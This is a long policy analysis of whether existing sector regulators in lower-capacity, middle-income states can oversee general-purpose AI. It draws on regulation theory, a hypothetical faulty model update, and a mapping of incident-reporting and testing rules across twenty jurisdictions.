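# Can existing sector regulators in lower-capacity states oversee general-purpose AI without a dedicated agency?

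## What there is to oversee, and who would do it

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as answering questions, summarising documents or writing software, and companies build it into many different products. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do some services that look nothing like a chatbot, such as customer complaints desks and medical advice lines.

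Most countries already regulate the fields where general-purpose AI is used. They do this through sector regulators, which are public bodies with legal powers over one field. For example, a central bank supervises banks, a medicines authority approves medical devices, and a transport authority licenses operators. Many middle-income countries are now deciding whether these regulators can oversee general-purpose AI as part of their existing work or whether to create a new agency. The national AI plans of South Africa and India both address this question.

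The term "general-purpose AI" entered regulation through the European Union's AI Act of 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a study of the rules in places that host no leading AI developer, quotes the Act's definition: a model that learns from large amounts of data and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however it is sold. According to the study, a model acquires its abilities in training, every product built on it inherits them, and nobody can see all of them by looking at one product.

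Checks and duties can therefore apply to the model and the company that built it (model-level oversight) or to a particular use, such as a credit decision or a diagnosis (use-level oversight).

### Providers abroad, deployers at home

The company that builds and releases a model is its provider. An organisation, such as a bank or a hospital, that uses the model in its own service is a deployer. Often the two never deal with each other directly. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a maize farmer in Brazil who sends a photo of a diseased plant to an app. The app's developers may work in India, and the underlying model may come from the United States. The two roles can also overlap, because a deployer can fine-tune a model (train it further on its own data), which can undo protections that the provider built in.

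Leading AI providers are concentrated in very few countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey, counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. OpenAI released 19 of these models, Google 12 and China's Alibaba 11. The list is hand-picked, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the concentration is clear.

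Of those seven places, only China is middle-income. Human Progress reports in *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High-Income Group* that China's income per person is $14,230, which is $145 below the high-income line.

Cost explains much of this. The hardware for the world's most expensive AI supercomputer as of June 2025, owned by the American company xAI, cost more than $7 billion. The World Bank projects that five American companies will spend over $750 billion on capital investment in 2026, more than the annual output of Argentina or Thailand. Early leaders also pull further ahead because companies with more users gather more data and skilled researchers move to where others already work.

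Using a model is cheap by comparison. In late 2022, processing a million tokens (fragments of words) with a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost about $20. Two years later it cost $0.07. Developers can also download open-weight models, whose trained parameters the provider publishes, and run them on their own machines. Lelapa AI in South Africa and Sarvam AI in India publish open models, so middle-income countries do have providers, though not leading ones. Usually a country has many deployers but, as Schwab and colleagues put it, "cannot license or tax" their most important suppliers.

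### Why income is a rough guide to capacity

"Middle-income" is a World Bank category with exact borders. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the ones in force until June 2027, which rest on gross national income per person in 2025:

| Group | Income per person |
|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 |
| High | more than $14,375 |

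These income lines don't measure how well a state regulates. The World Bank first drew them in the late 1980s to match its lending policies, according to Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* Countries can also cross them for reasons unrelated to government. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that Jordan became upper-middle-income this year largely because its statisticians found the economy to be nearly 10% bigger than they had thought. Togo left the low-income group mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7%.

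Wealth does not guarantee enforcement either. In an assessment of data protection in 53 economies, the World Bank found that every income group fell below the minimum practices needed to put the rules into effect. Italy's data protection authority fined the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022 and has been unable to enforce the fine.

A lower-capacity state is one whose regulators lack the staff, money, skills or independence to do all of their present work. Many middle-income countries fit that description, though capacity usually varies between regulators. A country can have a strong central bank and a weak health regulator, and that difference affects which of them could take on AI.

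### The tasks of oversight

Overseeing a general-purpose model involves seven tasks, which run roughly from before its release to after something has gone wrong.

| Task | Level | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | Model | Early access, and specialists who can design the tests |
| Assessing society-wide risk | Model | Knowledge of the model's abilities and of how many services depend on it |
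| Approving products that contain it | Use | Power to keep a product off the market |
| Supervising the firms that use it | Use | Licences, inspections and penalties |
| Receiving incident reports | Use | A duty on firms to report, and a threshold for doing so |
| Adding reports up across sectors | Model | Reports from every sector that name the model and its version |
| Compelling a foreign company to act | Model | Legal reach, or something the company wants |

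Some of these labels are debatable. Incident reporting would be partly model-level if a state required providers as well as deployers to report. But a hospital or bank normally reports incidents in its own service to the regulator that licenses it. Combining reports relies on information about uses, but its purpose is to find faults in the model that no single use reveals.

Pre-release testing depends most on the provider's goodwill. Stanford HAI found that companies offered 45 of 95 notable models in 2025 through an API, and released 80 of the 95 without their training code. An outsider can question a model once it is on sale, but before then the provider decides who gets access.

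A regulator can carry out some tasks without full legal force or its own laboratory. It can issue soft law, meaning guidance that creates no legal duty but that firms may follow because their regulator expects it. It can also practise reliance, which means using another authority's assessment in making its own decision, as when a small medicines authority approves a drug based partly on a larger authority's review.

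### Four ways to divide the work

A country can rely on its sector regulators alone, with each extending its current work to cover AI in its own field. The World Bank lists existing expertise, low cost and speed as advantages of this approach. But the regulators' staff may already have too much to do and know little about AI, and some problems will fall outside every regulator's remit.

A country can keep that arrangement and add a coordinating body, a committee or office that aligns regulators' work on AI but cannot compel or punish firms. Egypt comes close to this. Its National Council for Artificial Intelligence, created in 2019, sets strategy and regulatory direction under the communications minister, while the telecoms and data protection regulators apply the rules. The data protection regulator only began operating in late 2025. Such councils cost little, but they tend to decide slowly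 and cannot carry out their decisions.

Alternatively, sector regulators can keep their own powers while drawing on a shared unit of AI specialists. The World Bank suggests common hubs of expertise because a country may not be able to build AI skills inside every regulator that needs them.

The last option is a dedicated AI agency, a public body that regulates AI across all sectors with its own staff and enforcement powers. It concentrates scarce expertise and signals that the government is serious. But it is expensive, may overlap with existing regulators, and may change nothing in practice without enough money. The World Bank finds an AI agency in 10% of low-income countries, 29% of lower-middle-income, 24% of upper-middle-income and 39% of high-income ones. These figures include safety institutes and standards bodies, so the share of countries with an agency that can fine a company is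 probably lower.

In practice, countries mix these arrangements. Singapore has no single AI regulator. Its financial, competition and data protection authorities each apply AI principles in their own fields, a ministry sets the direction, and a separate safety institute works on testing methods.

### One faulty update in three sectors

To see what each task would catch, suppose a foreign provider releases a new version of its model that is better at most things but tends to ignore the end of long messages that mix two languages. A bank uses the model in its complaints assistant, a clinic in a triage tool that ranks patients by urgency, and a transport operator in a dispatch system that reads drivers' notes and assigns buses. None of the three has changed anything. This is realistic, since the World Bank notes that consecutive versions of one model can respond differently to the same prompts.

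A customer ends a long complaint about fees by mentioning a transfer she never made, and the assistant files the complaint as a question about fees. A patient describes a headache at length and then mentions chest pain, and the tool puts him in the routine queue. A driver's note about a late start ends by mentioning soft brakes, and the system sends the bus out again.

The provider tested the update before release, mostly in English, and found no problems. Nobody in the country tested it, because nobody there knew it was coming. Nobody had assessed the society-wide risk of a bank, a clinic and a bus company all depending on one model either. The central bank may keep a list of its banks' software suppliers, but the list covers only the financial sector.

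Product approval does not help much. The health regulator approved the triage tool last year, when it ran on the earlier version, and the approval still stands although the tool now behaves differently. The complaints assistant and the dispatch system never needed approval.

Supervision does better. A bank examiner who samples complaint files can find fraud cases under the wrong heading and tell the bank to have staff sort complaints again. A health inspector can order a clinic to switch the tool off, and a transport inspector can take a bus out of service and require that a person read the drivers' notes. Inspectors need no knowledge of AI to give these orders, and each order stops the harm at one firm. But each inspector can also blame an ordinary cause, such as careless clerks, a hurried nurse or poor maintenance, and has little reason to look further.

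The incident reports reflect those explanations. The bank's forty misfiled complaints fall below the reporting threshold, so the bank does not report them. The clinic reports a clinical error and the operator reports a brake defect. Neither report mentions the model, because the forms have no field for it.

That leaves nothing to combine, and none of the three regulators can see the common cause. Existing rules have the same gap. Schwab and colleagues found no mechanism in the jurisdictions they studied for combining related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. They note that Gomez and colleagues had already found this gap when comparing the EU's AI Act with California's law on the most advanced models.

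A coordinating body would spot the pattern only if all three regulators brought their cases to the same meeting and someone asked which model was involved. A shared technical unit would have a better chance. If two regulators asked the same specialists for help, the specialists could run the same messages through the old and new versions of the model and see the difference, provided the old version was still available. A dedicated agency could require all three firms to report to it directly and identify the model, but it would still need people who understand why a line about soft brakes matters.

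### Getting a foreign provider to act

Once the fault is found, the last task is to get the provider to fix it. The argument that a middle-income country can do this rests on market access. Providers want customers and users, and a state controls the terms of access because it can block a service, fine the company or decline to buy.

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, distinguish developer states, where companies build the models, from deployer states, which are most of the world. They argue that deployer states can enforce rules on local deployers fairly well because local courts can reach them. There are many deployers, rather than a few giants with a shared interest in lax enforcement, and firms that follow the rules want the regulator to pursue competitors that don't. Deployers would also benefit from duties on providers, since they would get safer models and could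 share liability.

This assumes a varied market of deployers and a regulator that can hire people who understand that market. Hacker and colleagues expect governments to recruit more easily for this work than for regulating big platforms, which seems optimistic for a lower-capacity state. They also concede that foreign model providers are much harder to regulate, because only a handful of states can enforce their rules abroad.

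The World Bank reports that in 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta for breaking consumer, data protection and privacy laws, and that Meta then said it might leave the country. The dispute was not about an AI model, but an AI provider could make the same threat, and a country with fewer users than Nigeria would have less bargaining power.

According to Schwab and colleagues, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that states without a leading AI developer have little prospect of constraining one. The EU has repeatedly delayed its own AI Act, and the US government treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity. He concludes that these states should focus on how organisations deploy models. Schwab and colleagues accept that such states cannot bind leading developers on their own, but think they still matter because they are large markets and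 their neighbours copy their rules.

There is also a risk that providers comply only on paper. A provider can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents, giving European customers full risk assessments and others minimal disclosure. However, some argue that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that building a separate model for each market costs too much, so the European version becomes the global one. A middle-income country would then benefit without having to ask, but only from fixes to problems that Europeans look for, which may not include faults that appear when messages mix two of the country's own languages.

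Hacker and colleagues propose that deployer states act together in setting technical standards, where each national body usually has one vote. But developing countries still hold only a third of the seats on the main international committee for AI standards.

A sector regulator can also work through the firms it already licenses. In the faulty-update case, the central bank could require every bank to buy only from suppliers that announce model updates in advance and let customers keep the old version for a while. The provider would receive no order itself, but it would have to decide whether the combined business of that country's banks justified meeting those conditions.

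## Theory: one regulator or several when skills are scarce

A central bank that requires banks to buy AI only from suppliers who announce updates needs staff who can tell whether an announcement is complete. In most middle-income countries, sector regulators, a shared technical unit and a dedicated AI agency would all have to hire from the same small group of specialists. The arrangements differ mainly in where those specialists work and who directs them. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1990s, when many poorer countries began to set up independent regulators for electricity, water and telephones.

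Many of those reforms disappointed. In 2000 Mali privatised its water and electricity company on the advice of international advisers, who recommended a model that had worked in richer countries. Prices would cover costs, and an independent regulator would limit political involvement. But much of the population could not afford the higher prices, so the government subsidised the company, which drew politicians back into constant negotiation. In 2005 experts could not agree on how to repair the arrangement, and the foreign operator left soon afterwards.

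Estache and Wren-Lewis (2009), in *Toward a Theory of Regulation for Developing Countries*, blame many such failures on a theory that assumed strong institutions. Their survey builds on the work of the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont, who spent his last years adapting the theory of regulation to poorer countries. Wren-Lewis (2010), in *Regulation of Utilities in Developing Countries*, gives another version of the survey that includes the Mali case. It groups the institutional weaknesses under capacity, accountability, commitment and fiscal efficiency.

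### Four weaknesses

Limited capacity means too little money and too few skilled people. In a 2005 survey by Kirkpatrick, Parker and Zhang, cited by Wren-Lewis, 44% of regulators in developing countries admitted that they poorly understood the different ways to regulate profits and prices, which was their main job. Pay is part of the reason. A third of the agencies in a 2002 African survey had to pay salaries set by the government, and AI specialists have better job offers than most.

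When accountability is limited, a regulator can serve someone other than the public without much risk. The usual worry is capture, where the regulated firm wins the regulator over with bribes or favours.

Limited commitment means that governments and firms do not always keep their promises. In Latin America between 1985 and 2000, they renegotiated more than 40% of infrastructure concessions outside telecoms. Governments were sometimes the ones to break their promises, but firms did so too. In Tanzania, the regulator tried to hold mobile operators to regional licences, but the dominant operator expanded across the country anyway. With foreign AI providers, the bigger risk is that the firm breaks its promises, because it invests little in a typical middle-income country and so has little to lose there. Broken government promises would hurt local deployers and developers more, since they need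 to know that the rules will last as long as their investment.

The fourth weakness is the cost of raising money. Taxes distort the economy, so a dollar of public spending costs society more than a dollar. Laffont put the extra cost per dollar at about 30 cents in developed countries and well over a dollar in many developing ones. At those rates, an AI agency with a budget of $5 million would cost society about $6.5 million in a developed country and more than $10 million in many developing ones.

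### When a shared team saves people

The theory favours fewer agencies if capacity is the only consideration. Wren-Lewis argues that a regulator covering several sectors can better afford professionals, and that its experts learn from one another. Lawyers are the standard example, because many legal questions are the same in electricity and water. The skills needed to oversee AI probably transfer less fully. Someone who can test whether a model ignores the end of a long message can do so for a bank or a clinic, but only a clinician knows which symptoms are dangerous to miss.

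An example with invented numbers shows how much pooling might save. Suppose that a health, a finance and a transport regulator each need an AI team of at least five people: two who can test models, a data analyst, a security specialist and a lawyer. A smaller team would not work because no member can stand in for another. Suppose also that each regulator has only enough AI work to occupy two people. The three regulators would then need 15 people between them to do the work of six.

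A single shared team could do the same work with six people and still fill all five roles. But its members would lose time learning three sets of rules, waiting for permission to see files and arguing about whose case comes first. The team would need eight people if they lost a quarter of their time, and 15 if they lost 60%, at which point sharing would no longer have an advantage.

The result depends heavily on how much work there is:

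| AI work per regulator (full-time people) | Three separate teams | Shared team, no time lost | Shared team, a quarter of time lost | Time loss at which sharing stops saving staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 8 | 60% |
| 3 | 15 | 9 | 12 | 40% |
| 4 | 15 | 12 | 16 | 20% |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 0% |

Sharing a team saves staff as long as the fraction of time lost to coordination is smaller than the fraction separate teams would spend idle. Each regulator would also need somebody who can frame a question for the shared team and act on the answer. Adding one such person per regulator lowers the break-even point in the first row from 60% to 50%.

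For a lower-capacity state, the more realistic question may be how to use the people it can hire. Suppose it can hire eight. Split among three regulators, they would form three teams, each too small to function. As a single team, they could do all the work in the first row if coordination took no more than a quarter of their time.

The table also suggests that pooling suits the early years best. As banks, clinics and bus companies come to use AI in most of what they do, each regulator would have enough work to keep its own team busy.

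### Why separate regulators are harder to capture

The case for several regulators comes from the second weakness, poor accountability. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that splitting regulatory tasks among self-interested regulators can protect against capture. Wren-Lewis gives a simplified version of their model.

A firm has a secret that is worth money to it. In the original setting, the secret is that its costs are low, and the government could cut its prices if it knew. A regulator sometimes discovers the secret and can hide what it found, but cannot fake evidence. The firm will offer a bribe of up to the secret's full value, so the government has to reward the regulator for honest reports by at least what the bribe would be worth to the regulator. Bribes lose some of their value because both sides have to conceal them. If the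 secret is worth 100 and the regulator would get only 80% of a bribe's value, the reward must be at least 80. Where accountability is stronger and bribes are harder to hide, the reward can be smaller.

Now suppose there are two ways of finding the secret, each of which works half the time, independently of the other. A single regulator that uses both methods finds the secret in 75% of cases, and the government pays the reward each time, at an average cost of 60. If two regulators have one method each, both find the secret in 25% of cases. In those cases the firm gains nothing by bribing either regulator, because the other would report the secret. The government pays only in the 50% of cases where exactly one regulator has the evidence, so the average cost falls to 40.

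The result depends on regulators not colluding with each other, and Wren-Lewis notes that weak accountability makes such collusion more likely. Laffont and Martimort also assume that a regulator offers only secret deals that the firm would accept whatever its true costs. In the simplified model, the government above the regulators is honest, although in many developing countries people fear the government's corruption more than the regulator's.

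Having several regulators makes it harder to hide a problem with AI mainly when more than one of them can detect it. A central bank cannot report on a clinic, so assigning banks and clinics to different regulators does little to stop either regulator from hiding a problem in its own sector. But both could detect a fault in a model that banks and clinics share. If the provider persuaded one regulator to keep quiet about the fault, another could still report it.

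That protection helps little if none of the regulators can recognise the fault. In an invented example, each of three regulators has a 5% chance of recognising a faulty model from its own cases, while a shared unit with proper tests has a 60% chance. Even if nobody bribes the three regulators, at least one finds the fault only 14% of the time. The shared unit does better unless it hides more than three-quarters of what it finds. But if each regulator's own chance rises to 30%, the three together find 66% of faults, more than even a shared unit that hides nothing. So capture becomes a strong argument for separate AI teams only once each regulator has some skill of its own.

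A second argument for several regulators is that changing a deal is harder when several bodies have to agree. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, explains that multiple regulators exist because governments have limited ability to keep promises. In Martimort's model, having several regulators also reduces economic efficiency somewhat.

Wren-Lewis concludes that there is no theory for weighing these arguments against each other. Practitioners have tended to recommend agencies that cover several sectors, in effect treating scarce skills as the more urgent problem.

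### Copied forms and early loads

All of this assumes that a new agency does some regulating. *Capability Traps*, by Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, describes two ways it may fail to.

The first is isomorphic mimicry, which means copying the form of an institution that works elsewhere without its ability to function. A country might pass a law modelled on the EU's AI Act and appoint a board to enforce it, yet have nobody who can test a model. This also hides the problem, because outsiders see a country with an AI regulator. *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2012) adds that such bodies often keep receiving money and legitimacy even though their performance has not improved, which weakens the pressure to do better.

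The second is premature load bearing, where an institution gets more work than it can yet handle, which can weaken it or even make it collapse. *Looking Like a State* (2013), by the same three authors, argues that unrealistic demands also undercut local learning and political support for the reform. A new AI agency that had to take on all seven oversight tasks on its opening day would be at obvious risk. Even an optional project can strain a regulator. The World Bank reports that a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which firms test products with the regulator, has cost between about $25,000 and more than $1 million in financial technology, and it warns that sandboxes can take staff away from core supervision.

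Wren-Lewis, arguing from economics, similarly advises that a new agency start with a few basic tasks, do them well and take on more as its reputation grows. The thesis's statistical analysis of Latin American electricity firms also suggests that new independent regulators raised efficiency where their governance was strong and may have lowered it where their governance was weak.

The mimicry idea is much easier to apply in hindsight. An agency with a law, an office and no decisions after one year may be an empty copy, or it may just be young. Observers can tell which only by following what it does over several years. Premature load bearing is also a risk for old institutions. If a health regulator already cannot inspect its hospitals, giving it AI duties instead of creating a new body does not avoid that risk.

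### Existing regulators, one new body, or one after the other

In a 2023 white paper, Britain asked its existing regulators to work out how to apply five common AI principles in their own fields and to identify gaps. The best argument for this approach is that the harm happens at a bank, a clinic or a bus company, where a regulator already has the power to stop it, so work can begin without a new law.

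Existing rules may also be more predictable than a new body with wide discretion. In the 1960s, Jamaica's government replaced detailed, court-enforced telecoms licences with an independent regulator. Investment then fell sharply, probably because operators feared how the regulator would use its discretion.

This argument is strong for use-level oversight by regulators that already function, but much weaker elsewhere. In a World Bank survey, 43% of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, against 15% in high-income ones. Even in Britain, the Alan Turing Institute, a national AI research centre, found that regulators in several sectors lacked AI skills and coordinated too little. There would also still be no regulator responsible for the model-level tasks.

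The second position is to build one well-funded body. Bangladesh's draft AI policy for 2026 to 2030 leans this way. It names a single data governance authority as the central AI regulator, though that arrangement is not yet operating. The best argument for this position comes from the staffing calculation, because a country with eight specialists should not scatter them. One body could also combine reports from every sector and negotiate with a foreign provider on behalf of the whole country, whereas a central bank can offer only the business of the banks it supervises.

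This argument depends heavily on the agency being well funded, which is hardest for poorer states to deliver. The agency would also still have to coordinate with other regulators, because the central bank would continue to supervise the banks and hold their files. If the new agency hired its experts from existing regulators, it would weaken those regulators. It would also be a single target for capture, and independence on paper may not protect it. *What Anti‐Corruption Policy Can Learn* (2016) reports that, after two decades of independent infrastructure regulators, real independence from politics had proved hard to achieve and corruption persisted in both rich and poor countries.

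A technical unit shared by existing regulators would give most of a dedicated agency's staffing advantage without new enforcement powers. The case for a dedicated agency therefore rests on tasks that need legal authority over several sectors at once, such as requiring every firm to report incidents and name the model involved.

The third position, to which the World Bank comes closest, is to use existing regulators now and add a new body later. Its *World Development Report 2026* advises countries with low regulatory capacity to start by applying existing laws, finding out where they fall short and using voluntary international standards. The Bank recommends a body that sets common direction while sector regulators handle oversight. It sees a place for new institutions in functions that need their own staff and independence, such as safety testing, but sets no date for creating them. It also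 considers it too early to say whether broad AI laws are the best approach for developing countries.

The best argument for waiting is that a country can learn what it needs before paying for it. The regulatory models it might copy are also unfinished, as the EU has postponed most of its duties on high-risk AI until December 2027. After two years of handling real cases, a government would know whether it lacks legal powers, staff or bargaining strength, each of which needs a different remedy.

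But this third position depends on a promise to act later, and limited commitment is one of the four weaknesses. Existing regulators may come to defend their budgets and data against the newcomer, which the World Bank itself treats as a root cause of fragmented government. The staffing calculation also favours pooling experts at the start, when there is little work, and separate teams afterwards. A government that leaves its regulators to cope alone now and pools their experts in five years would be doing this in the wrong order. The third position is therefore most convincing when the government sets up the shared technical unit first and postpones only the decision about a new agency with its own powers.

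### What the evidence would have to look like

Each of these arguments implies something that observers could check:

| Argument | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing powers cover most uses of AI | Regulators apply old laws to AI without waiting for new ones | Regulators leave AI cases alone, or courts rule that the old laws do not reach them |
| A strong sector regulator can take on AI | Regulators with good outside ratings act on AI first | Highly rated regulators also lack AI skills and open no cases |
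| A new body does better | Countries that created new regulators in other fields improved more than similar countries that did not | No improvement, or improvement only where institutions were already strong |
| New bodies in weaker states copy the form | AI bodies with laws and boards but few staff and no decisions | Young AI bodies that order changes and see firms comply |
| New agencies should start small | Agencies with narrow first tasks survive and grow | Agencies with broad first tasks do just as well |
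| Scarce experts should work together | Regulators bring cases to shared experts and act on the answers | Shared experts wait for cases or lose most of their time to coordination |
| A new body can come later | Governments set a date or condition and keep to it | Temporary arrangements become permanent |

The third row is the hardest to test. High-income countries have AI agencies more often than poorer ones, but they also tend to have stronger regulators of every kind, so in a simple comparison the effects of a stronger state would look like effects of the agency. The fifth row is hard to test for a similar reason, because governments may give narrow tasks to agencies they already expect to struggle.

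## What powers existing regulators hold over general-purpose models

Banking law lets an examiner order a bank to stop misfiling complaints. Whether anyone in the country has similar power over the model behind the bank's assistant depends on what lawmakers and regulators have written. In the summer of 2026, Schwab and colleagues read the legal and regulatory texts of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer. They covered the EU, thirteen high-income places such as Japan, Chile and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and only six middle-income countries: Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. Most of their totals therefore describe states richer than those now choosing between existing regulators and a new agency.

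### What the researchers counted

Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators for rules on assessing society-wide risk, testing models, banning particular uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They counted a law, guideline, strategy or bill only if it defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or if its rules responded to risks specific to such models. A language model proposed most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. They found 101 documents containing 382 relevant provisions. A provision is usually one section of a document, so a long guideline adds more to the total than a short, strict law.

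Schwab and colleagues also recorded 205 absences, where they found no rule on a subject in a jurisdiction. They counted an absence as confirmed only if a researcher had completed the search and found nothing, and an outside expert who reviewed the results knew of nothing missing. Otherwise they marked the entry "coverage uncertain". Unlike most lists of AI policies, this separates countries without a rule from countries that nobody searched properly. Schwab and colleagues warn that a better-funded search, or one by native speakers, could overturn some of the absences.

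The test for inclusion in the count matters even more here because it excludes ordinary law. Many countries have a medicines law that lets a regulator withdraw any unsafe device. The mapping would omit such a law because it is not about AI, yet that law may be the strongest power anyone in the country holds over a triage tool. A state with an empty entry has written nothing specific to general-purpose AI, but its regulators may still have power over how it is used.

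### Old bodies have the powers, but not over providers

The documents name 144 public bodies. Of these, 113 existed before AI became part of their work, and roughly 65 of them can enforce rules. Governments created or proposed the other 31 specifically for AI, and only four of those have or would have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the UAE, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill.

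The researchers classify nine of the 144 as dedicated AI regulators, but five of these are institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which can test a model but cannot order anyone to fix it. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, and only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings.

Most new AI bodies can only measure and advise, which is good evidence for one part of the case for existing regulators. But existing regulators mostly have power over the firms they already supervise, and those firms deploy general-purpose models rather than develop them.

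Of the 382 provisions, 97 apply to a single sector. Only 25 of the 97 place a duty on a provider, and only four concern testing the model itself. Three of those four come from Singapore's guidelines on AI in healthcare and one from a report by Britain's competition authority, and none is enforceable. Financial services have 21 provisions, health has eight (all from Singapore), and transport has none.

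Economy-wide rules do little more than sector rules to require testing. Of the 136 provisions on testing and checking AI across both kinds of rules, only six are legally binding. At most two of the six oblige the company that built a model to test it, one in EU law and one in South Korean law. These two provisions cover different sets of models. The EU presumes that its strictest duties apply once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A provider could therefore have to run a full set of tests for European regulators on a model that falls outside the South Korean rules.

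In 90 of the 136 provisions, organisations check their own systems. Most provisions also specify a type of test but not what result would count as a pass. This limits what a small regulator could gain from reliance. It might receive a provider's report that safety testing took place but have no standard for judging the results.

Duties to assess society-wide risk have a similar weakness. Almost half of them fall on public authorities, but none of those authorities has to assess a model before its release. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions require whoever makes an assessment to send it to a named authority.

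### How guidance can bind without a statute

Financial supervisors have used soft law to act faster than legislatures. The mapping includes five documents on AI in finance. None is a law, but together they contain 15 of the 55 provisions that Schwab and colleagues classify as soft law that an authority could enforce.

A central bank's note on AI can influence banks even if it has no legal force, because the central bank supervises and licenses them. Its examiners already visit the banks on its register and can ask what each one has done about the note. Those examiners also judge whether a bank is well run and can ultimately threaten its licence, so most banks will find it easier to comply. An expert who reviewed the findings for the UAE said that its central bank's 2026 note on AI works like binding law for this reason.

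The note can also affect the provider indirectly, because the UAE's central bank expects banks and other licensed firms to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. Banks already check other software suppliers in much the same way.

The legal basis seems to matter less than the regulator's relationship with the firms it supervises. Israel's guidance rests on rules against money laundering, the UAE's on consumer protection, Britain's on keeping services running during disruption, and South Korea's on ordinary bank supervision. Outside finance, Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies tell customers when they are using AI. Industry resisted at first, but according to one expert, chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

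Two problems weaken this evidence for lower-capacity states. The first is that the researchers counted a recommendation as enforceable if the body that issued it had enforcement powers, whether or not it had ever used them. South Korea's financial guidelines therefore count as enforceable, although they are voluntary and set no penalty for a firm that fails to report an incident. When the researchers classified recommendations by what backed them, only 32 had an enforcement route, rather than 55.

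The other problem is that all 15 enforceable provisions in finance come from high-income states (the UAE, South Korea, Britain and Israel). The fifth document, from India, adds none because an advisory committee of the central bank wrote it and the bank has not turned it into instructions. Such guidance works when a bank expects an examiner to come, ask about AI and understand the answer. A central bank that rarely inspects could copy the UAE's note word for word with little effect.

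### One incident, four links

Incident reporting is the clearest example of what happens when a state extends an existing duty to AI. To work, a reporting duty must specify who receives the report, what must be reported, the deadline, and the consequence of not reporting. Of the 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents that the mapping found, only three state both a deadline and a consequence.

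Suppose a bank's AI assistant files a customer's fraud report as a question about fees, so nobody freezes her account and she loses her savings. If the bank later works out that the assistant was at fault, whom must it tell?

If the bank is in South Korea, the financial guidelines direct it to report an AI incident to its supervisor when the incident has become, or may become, a risk to the financial system. The loss of one customer's savings does not meet that test, and neither do forty misfiled complaints. If ten banks used the same faulty model, the combined harm might be serious enough, but each bank would see only its own share. The guidelines also tell banks to report "immediately" without setting a deadline, and they include no penalty for failing to report.

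If the bank is in India, it must report cyber incidents within six hours to CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, which has added AI-assisted attacks to the incidents that must be reported. But this duty may not apply here, because the assistant's mistake was not an attack, and if the thief persuaded the customer to give away her password, he may not have broken into the bank's systems either.

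Israel's anti-money-laundering authority now tells firms to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes makes them suspicious, so the bank might have to file one. If the thief had used a cloned voice, the bank would report the thief, but the authority would learn nothing about the assistant.

Data protection law would not help in any of these places unless personal data had leaked. In the EU, all five reporting provisions put the duty on the provider, which may never hear about this customer.

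| Rule | Who receives the report | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | Serious incident | Shorter for more severe incidents | Fine |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The EU's AI Office | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Fine |
| Brazil, rules for the courts | Another state body | Harmful event involving generative AI in the courts | 72 hours | Order to correct the problem |
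| South Korea, financial guidelines | Financial supervisor | AI incident that may threaten the financial system | "Immediately" | None |
| India, cyber-incident guidelines | CERT-In | Cyber incident, including AI-assisted attacks | Six hours | None stated |
| Israel, money-laundering guidance | Anti-money-laundering authority | Suspicion arising from generative AI or deepfakes | None of its own | None of its own |

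Reporting duties borrowed from other rules apply to the events they were written for, such as a theft, a hack or a leak, and a model can fail badly without causing any of these. This may be fairly easy to fix. Israel and India each changed which events firms must report but kept the existing reporting channel. A central bank could do the same by adding "failure of an AI system that affected customers" to its incident form, with fields for the model's name and version.

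Mature financial regimes require firms to group incidents that share a cause, as Schwab and colleagues point out, but the AI rules do not. Under such a requirement, the bank would have to ask why forty complaints went astray in the same month, and would trace the problem to the assistant.

Leaving out penalties can sometimes help a regulator. A committee of India's central bank recommended a tolerant approach to encourage firms to report early, and the government's guidelines propose a national incident database without the threat of punishment. This could suit a regulator with few inspectors, which depends heavily on what firms choose to tell it. The regulator would still need to define clearly what counts as an incident, because a bank cannot report one that it does not recognise.

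### Six middle-income countries

No health, transport or finance regulator in the six middle-income countries has issued an enforceable rule specific to general-purpose AI. The measures these countries do have come mostly from other parts of the state.

Brazil has 18 binding provisions, more than any other jurisdiction except the EU, in three documents that deal with courts, elections and crime. The strongest is a 2025 resolution by the National Council of Justice, which governs the country's courts. It is the only sector document in the mapping that covers all four subjects, and it contains the 72-hour reporting rule. But the council's task was unusually easy because it was writing rules for courts under its own authority and did not have to force a private company to do anything. The electoral court's 2026 resolution covers those who distribute synthetic campaign material but not the developer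 of the model that made it.

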